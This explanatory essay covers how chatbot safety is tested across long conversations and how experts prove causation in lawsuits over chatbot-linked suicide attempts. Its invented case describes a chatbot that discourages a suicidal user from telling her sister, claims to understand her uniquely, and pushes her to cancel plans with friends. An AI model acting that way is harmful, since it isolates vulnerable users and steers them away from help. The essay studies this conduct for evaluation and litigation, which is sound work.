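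Such tests, like other replays, keep the user's messages fixed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced new tests that simulate extended conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) gives results for tests in which a simulated user reacts to each reply. The share of replies that followed OpenAI's policies was 99.9% for mental health, 96.3% for emotional reliance and 91.3% for self-harm.

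Those are shares of messages, so they don't show how many conversations were safe. If violations of the self-harm policy occurred independently, the share of 20-reply conversations without any would be

0.913²⁰ ≈ 16%

If the violations were instead confined to conversations in which every reply was a violation, 91% of conversations would have none. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the actual share of conversations without violations. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the simulated users to be adversarial. The company also reported no increase in undesirable replies when it tested the model with real users, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test differed.

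Risk can also build up across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI's updates also improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

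The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. Because they can affect a reply and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time, a family's lawyer should ask for them along with the stored memory.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests that use conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI also ran these tests with safety information from other conversations, and reported significant gains on every set. These tests are much closer to the facts alleged in the lawsuits than a single alarming prompt is. But OpenAI writes, runs and grades them itself, so outsiders need access to the conversations to judge whether the tests are hard enough.

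### From 20 turns to thousands

Even the longer tests cover a tiny part of a long relationship. The longest log in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* would amount to about 60,000 turns.

| Test | Longest history | Who wrote the user's messages |
|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | 10 turns | A language model |
| *The Assistant Axis* | 15 turns | A language model |
| Cheng and colleagues | 20 turns | A language model |
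| Liao and colleagues | 20 turns | A language model |
| DelusionEval | About 200 turns | People who reported harm |
| Jain and colleagues | 277 turns | College students |

Nobody knows how to extrapolate from short tests to long conversations. Suppose one chatbot gives harmful replies in 0.1% of turns throughout. Another starts at the same rate, but its rate rises steadily by 0.1 percentage points every thousand turns. In a 20-turn test, both would give a harmful reply in about 2% of conversations, and no realistic number of conversations would distinguish them. Over 5,000 turns, the first would give five harmful replies on average and the second more than 17.

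The risk could also level off. Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns because most of their pilot conversations of 10 to 30 turns had converged by about turn 15. That is a sensible reason to stop a simulation, but the convergence may reflect the simulated users more than the chatbots. A language model playing a distressed person may run out of new things to write, while a real person can come back the next day with more to say after an argument, a bad night's sleep or a talk with a doctor.

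Several things that happen in long relationships cannot happen in 20 turns. The conversation outgrows the context window, so the software drops or summarizes the early part. The developer replaces the model but keeps the user's memory notes. The user becomes attached, whereas a language model can describe attachment but does not become attached. A good score in a short test is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot will behave well in the seventh month, and a bad score does not show that it gets steadily worse.

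### Designing a better test

A developer could start from real conversation histories, with the users' consent and their identities removed. Some should come from cases in which people reported harm, and others from a random sample of long-term users, including people who came to no harm. Without the second group, the developer can't tell how the chatbot responds to most people who confide in it, or whether a new safeguard makes it treat ordinary sadness as an emergency.

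To find out whether length matters, the developer can insert the same test message at several points in each history, such as turns 1, 20, 200 and 2,000, using a separate copy each time so that one insertion doesn't affect the later ones. Because the newest message is identical, a difference in the replies must come from the context or from chance. This avoids the main weakness of tests in which the user's demands grow with every turn, where the newest message changes along with the context. The test message has to make sense at each point, which rules out some of the most revealing messages.

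The test should also run over several sessions, once with memory switched on and once with it off. A simulated user might confide in the chatbot on Monday, ask for help with homework on Wednesday and return in distress a week later. The developer should test the finished app, not just the model behind it. Changing the model partway through some of the simulated relationships would show whether the new model safely handles notes saved by the old one.

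Evaluators should score each relationship as well as each reply. Useful measures for a relationship include whether any reply was gravely harmful, how long the chatbot took to recover after a bad reply, and whether it repeatedly presented itself as a substitute for other people. Evaluators should define such patterns before the test. For example, they might count a relationship as isolating if the chatbot discouraged the user from confiding in someone on three separate days.

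The sample size then depends on the number of relationships. If none of 300 simulated relationships contained a gravely harmful reply, the true share of relationships with such a reply would probably be below 1%, by the 3/n rule. At 5,000 turns each, the 300 relationships would require 1.5 million replies. OpenAI's replays before release have been on a similar scale, so a large developer could probably run a test of this size.

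Simulated users need their own checks, and even realistic ones can't replace trials with people. In SIM-VAIL, clinicians rated only 1% of the exchanges as clearly artificial, which is encouraging for conversations of 10 turns. For conversations of hundreds of turns, a better check would be to compare how often simulated users and people in real logs change the subject, disagree, disappear for a week or take advice. *Assistant Axis* used several models as the user, which makes it less likely that a result depends on one model's habits.

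The remaining uncertainty is a reason to keep measuring after release. OpenAI estimated that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in real conversations about severe mental health symptoms, and about 80% fewer in those showing emotional reliance. Clinicians who judged the model's replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so these percentages depend partly on who sets the standard. To learn whether the same few users received most of the bad replies, a company would have to follow individual users over months, with strict limits on who could see their messages.

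A company could learn still more from a randomized A/B test lasting several months, if it had good reason to think both versions were safe. OpenAI estimates that about 1,500 in every million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With a million users in each group, a difference of roughly 110 people, or 7%, would be larger than chance usually produces. The company could then see whether the gap widened after three or six months. It would also need follow-up surveys and, where users had agreed, health records, because people who leave the app or die stop sending messages.

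## Writing the finding

An expert has to reduce a coded log, a timeline, replay results and studies to a few sentences that a jury or a safety team can use. Each sentence should be no stronger than the evidence for it, which is hard when one conclusion depends on another. A worked example shows where the difficulties arise.

### An invented case

M is fictional, as are all the numbers in her case. She is 29 and had a five-month depressive episode three years before she first opened the chatbot, a general assistant. She confided in the chatbot for 14 months, and the log contains 60,000 messages, half of them hers. At the start of month 8, the company replaced the model with a new version. On the last night, M wrote that she wanted to die and was thinking of telling her sister. The chatbot replied that her sister would only panic and that nobody else understood M as it did. M attempted suicide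 within the hour and survived.

Before reading the last month of messages, the experts for both sides agree on the outcome (the suicide attempt that night) and on three comparisons. For the product's design, they ask what would have happened if the company had kept the older model. For the earlier conversation, they imagine safe replies in place of the harmful ones M received before the last night. For the final reply, they change only that reply, to one that encourages M to tell her sister.

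The company hands over the log, the memory notes, the system prompts and both models' weights. M's phone shows no use of other chatbots. She deleted two conversations in month 11 that the company can't recover, so the experts record that their contents are unknown.

For coding, a reply counts as harmful if it endorses M's hopelessness or discourages her from confiding in someone. A language model labels all 30,000 replies, and people check samples from before and after the update to correct for its errors. The experts estimate that 45 of 9,000 replies were harmful before the update (0.5%) and 840 of 21,000 after it (4%, plausibly 3% to 5%). M therefore received nearly 19 times as many harmful replies after the update, both because the rate was eight times as high and because she was writing more.

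The timeline helps in assessing some of the other possible causes. A check-up in month 7 found no depression. M's phone records show that she was awake past 3 a.m. most nights in month 9. She lost her job in month 10, when her employer closed the whole department. The job loss came too late to have started her decline but could have deepened it. A relapse unrelated to the chatbot remains possible. In 23 messages, M reports cancelling plans after the chatbot encouraged her to, and her friends' texts confirm 17 of the cancellations.

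The experts then replay 1,000 points chosen at random from after the update. The restored new model gives 39 harmful replies, close to the 4% in the log, so the restoration seems sound. The older model gives 10, so most of the rise to 4% came with the new model. The older model's rate had still doubled from 0.5% to 1%, perhaps because M's messages were darker by then and her history longer.

They also generate 400 replies to M's last message under each condition. The new model replies harmfully 54% of the time with the real history and 18% of the time when safe replies replace the earlier harmful ones. The older model replies harmfully 9% of the time with the real history.

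Evidence of how M would have responded to a safe reply has to come from her own life. Her phone has an unsent message to her sister that she began four minutes before the final reply arrived. M says she would have sent it, but she now knows what followed.

She had also written about suicide on 12 earlier nights. On eight of them, the chatbot urged her to contact someone, and she did so on six of those eight. She contacted someone on one of the other four nights. Even if the advice had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, so the gap is only modest evidence that the advice worked. She also made no attempt on the five nights when she contacted nobody, which weakens M's case.

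### Three separate conclusions

M's expert thinks a safe final reply would probably have prevented the attempt, mainly because of the unsent message. If the expert puts the probability at 70%, that figure is a judgement, not a measurement, but it is useful for checking whether the three conclusions are consistent.

If the earlier replies had been safe, the probability that the final reply would have been safe too is at least 1 − 18/54, or 67%. With the older model, it is at least 1 − 9/54, or 83%. Treating the two steps as independent, the probability of preventing the attempt by changing the final reply is at least

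Earlier conversation: 0.70 × 0.67 ≈ 47%

Design: 0.70 × 0.83 ≈ 58%

For the earlier conversation, each step is more likely than not, but the probability that both occurred is just under 50%. The harmful replies may also have affected M directly by encouraging her to withdraw from her friends, which could raise the probability above 50%. The expert can still conclude that the earlier conversation was a cause, but with less confidence than for the final reply, even though a reader of the log might find the 840 replies more shocking than the last one.

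| | Comparison | Conclusion | Confidence | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The company keeps the older model | More likely than not a cause | Moderate | Tests showing that the older model would have become just as harmful if it had written every reply from month 8 |
| Earlier conversation | Safe replies replace the earlier harmful ones | Slightly more likely than not a cause | Low | Texts showing that M was already cancelling plans before month 8 |
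| Final reply | Same history, but a safe last reply | More likely than not a cause | Moderate | A note showing a firm decision days before, or data showing that M never opened the reply |

In the written report, each conclusion should be short enough to read aloud in court. For the final reply, it could be:

> If the chatbot had encouraged M to tell her sister, it is more likely than not that she would not have attempted suicide that night. The main evidence is the message to her sister that she began but did not send. Her earlier depression and the loss of her job may also have contributed. A record of a firm decision before that evening would change this conclusion.

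The rest of the report lets the other side check the work. It should include the definitions and the date the experts fixed them, the gaps in the record, the error rates for coding, and every replay, including any that went against the conclusion.

### The same case with one thing changed

Suppose the chatbot had urged M to send the message and given her a crisis line, and she had attempted suicide anyway. There would then be no reason to count the final reply as a cause. The new model would still have had a 54% chance of replying harmfully at that moment, but M can't have been hurt by a reply she never received. Any contribution from the design or the earlier conversation must have come through its effect on M herself. The expert has good evidence that the chatbot encouraged her to isolate herself, but little evidence of how much this raised her risk. The right conclusion for both the design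 and the earlier conversation is "not established", which doesn't mean they made no difference.

Now suppose the final reply was harmful but the experts find no harmful replies before it. M has kept seeing her friends, and each model replies harmfully to her last message 2% of the time. The earlier conversation and the update are no longer plausible causes. A design claim would need another alternative design, such as a filter for replies that discourage a suicidal user from seeking help, and evidence that the filter would have caught this reply.

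Whether the final reply caused the harm is a closer question. In the earlier example with four risks, a harmful reply after a safe history raised the risk from 1% to 2%. The probability of necessity is therefore exactly 50%, and a plaintiff who proves only even odds loses. The unsent message could decide the question because it is evidence about M, while the 50% is an average for a group.

### What a court and an evaluator need

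A civil court needs a yes or no on each claim. On causation, a jury should answer yes whether it is 51% or 95% sure, and no if it is 49% sure. In California, the jurors would decide whether the conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. For a negligence claim, they might also need a psychiatrist's evidence on whether M could have resisted the impulse.

The expert doesn't have to separate every cause for jurors, who often do this themselves, as Judge Carolyn Kuhl notes in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025). Her example is an employee who blames her depression on being fired while she is also going through a divorce. The expert should leave out what the company knew or intended. Bloomberg Law's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) reports that Kuhl barred the plaintiffs' experts from discussing the companies' intentions.

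A safety evaluator needs to know how often the chatbot fails, how serious the failures are and what to fix. The evaluator can learn all of this without deciding what caused M's attempt. The evaluator might report that the new model replied harmfully about four times as often as the older one in M's later conversations, and that in the gravest situation tested, the new model discouraged a suicidal user from seeking help more than half the time. The evaluator might then recommend restoring the older model for such conversations and repeating the comparison on other users' logs, since no one can tell from one log how common the problem is.

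An evaluator can also act on weaker evidence. If there is only a 20% chance that the fault affects many users, a court would treat that as unproved, but it may be ample reason to restore the older model if this takes a day and does little harm. In the version of the case where the final reply is harmless, M might well lose her lawsuit while the company still had an urgent problem. The 2% failure rate in the other version could also be urgent in a widely used product.

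### Getting the expert's evidence admitted

A judge decides whether the jury will hear the expert. In federal courts, the judge applies *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) from the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. Much of this comes from Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), in which the US Supreme Court rejected an older requirement that a method be generally accepted in its field and told trial judges to check relevance and reliability themselves.

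The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied the rule in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025). Peter Engilis blamed his blood cancer on the weedkiller Roundup. His expert, an oncologist, used differential etiology, listing the possible causes and eliminating them until the most likely one remained. The oncologist eliminated obesity because a fact sheet described Engilis as "negative" for it. Monsanto's lawyer then produced records of a body mass index of about 33, above the usual obesity threshold of 30, and the oncologist conceded that he couldn't say whether Engilis was obese.

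The expert next argued that obesity does not cause this cancer, relying on his own experience and an article he had found on Google the night before. The Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of his opinion. Engilis had no other evidence that Roundup had caused his cancer, so he lost without a trial. The court did not require experts to rule out every other cause, but it did require their written reports to give sound reasons for any cause they ruled out. M's expert would therefore be safer acknowledging that M's earlier depression may have contributed than saying that it did not.

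California's state courts follow the Supreme Court of California's *Sargon v. Univ. Southern Cal* (2012). Judges should exclude expert opinions that are speculative, that rest on the wrong kind of material or that the material doesn't support, but they must not choose between competing experts. In *Sargon*, a dental implant company whose annual profits had peaked at about $101,000 sued a university for breaking a contract to test its product. The company's expert estimated the lost profits at $220 million to $1.18 billion by comparing it with the industry's giants. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the estimate.

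State courts may be more favorable to chatbot plaintiffs than federal courts. The Ninth Circuit stated in Engilis that there is no presumption in favour of admitting an expert, while Kuhl emphasized that, under Sargon, judges should be cautious about excluding one. She relied on Garner v. BNSF Railway (2024), in which a trial judge had excluded experts partly because no study linked diesel exhaust to a dead man's particular cancer. The Court of Appeal reversed, reasoning that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose their day in court because the research is incomplete.

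An expert still has to address unfavourable studies. Kuhl contrasted Garner with the Onglyza Product Cases (2023), in which the Court of Appeal upheld the exclusion of an expert on a diabetes drug. The expert had relied on a single trial, whose investigators warned that the result might be a false positive, and had not considered human studies that found no link. A chatbot expert would run a similar risk by citing Ibrahim and colleagues' finding of lower social satisfaction among users of a sycophantic chatbot but omitting their finding of no difference in emotional well-being.

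### Where the other side would attack

The replay is the most novel part of M's evidence. After Sargon, California still applies the general-acceptance test to new scientific techniques, so the company could argue that no scientific field has yet accepted replays as a way to explain a chatbot's reply. M's expert could answer that a replay is an ordinary controlled experiment on a computer program. It is unclear which argument would win. Matching the restored model to the log at 1,000 random points would help M in either court, because it would address the more practical objection that the expert tested the wrong system.

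The company could also challenge the use of a language model to code the log. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, believes Rule 702 already covers AI tools when a testifying expert relies on them. Its concerns include biased data, tools used for purposes their makers did not intend, and processes that nobody can interpret. To address these concerns, M's expert should measure the coding errors on M's own log and have people read every message that matters to the conclusions.

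The rules are less clear when no expert testifies. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no evidence rule squarely prevents a victim from testifying that ChatGPT identified the perpetrator. A relative could similarly try to testify that another chatbot read the log and blamed the company. The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap, but decided in May 2026 to study it further. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

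Courts may also exclude experts for treating different harms as one. In 2023, a federal court in New York excluded experts partly because they had analysed autism and ADHD together with other disorders. Kuhl rejected a similar objection in the social media cases, where the plaintiffs alleged a wide range of harms. M is suing over a suicide attempt, so her expert would have to explain why studies of loneliness or psychosis are relevant.

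The company's experts have to meet the same standards. Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that a federal judge excluded key defence opinions in the social media litigation in March 2026. But companies can present facts about a plaintiff's life. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of other possible causes, including sexual assault. M should therefore expect questions about the most painful events in her life.

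### Common errors and their signs

Hindsight makes a crisis look more predictable than it was. One sign of this is that nearly all the messages a report quotes as warnings come from the last few days. To test for it, an expert can give raters the transcripts of M's 13 bad nights in random order, without the final replies or the outcome, and ask which night ended in an attempt. If the raters do no better than chance, the report shouldn't describe the danger on the night of the attempt as obvious.

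Another warning sign is a striking quotation or count given without a total. If M's lawyers quote ten appalling replies, the report should add that there were 21,000 replies after the update. If the company cites 130 referrals to crisis services, the report should add that 410 messages called for one.

An expert might also write that the final reply was 40% responsible, the earlier conversation 35% and M's illness 25%. The expert can't name any observation that would have changed the 40% to 45%. Any such split, including Shapley shares, depends on a convention that the expert has to state. The trial judge in Sargon quoted an older warning about figures that convey a "delusive impression of exactness".

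The last error is to treat a risk in a population as proof about one person. A writer can spot it by replacing M's name with another user's. If the argument works equally well, it contains no evidence about M. One expert in Garner estimated that exposure like the dead man's would cause 2,864 to 3,875 extra cancers per million people, and concluded that diesel exhaust was more likely than not a cause of his cancer. The Court of Appeal held that opinion admissible, but a reader can infer little about one man from the estimate without knowing how many cancers would have occurred anyway.
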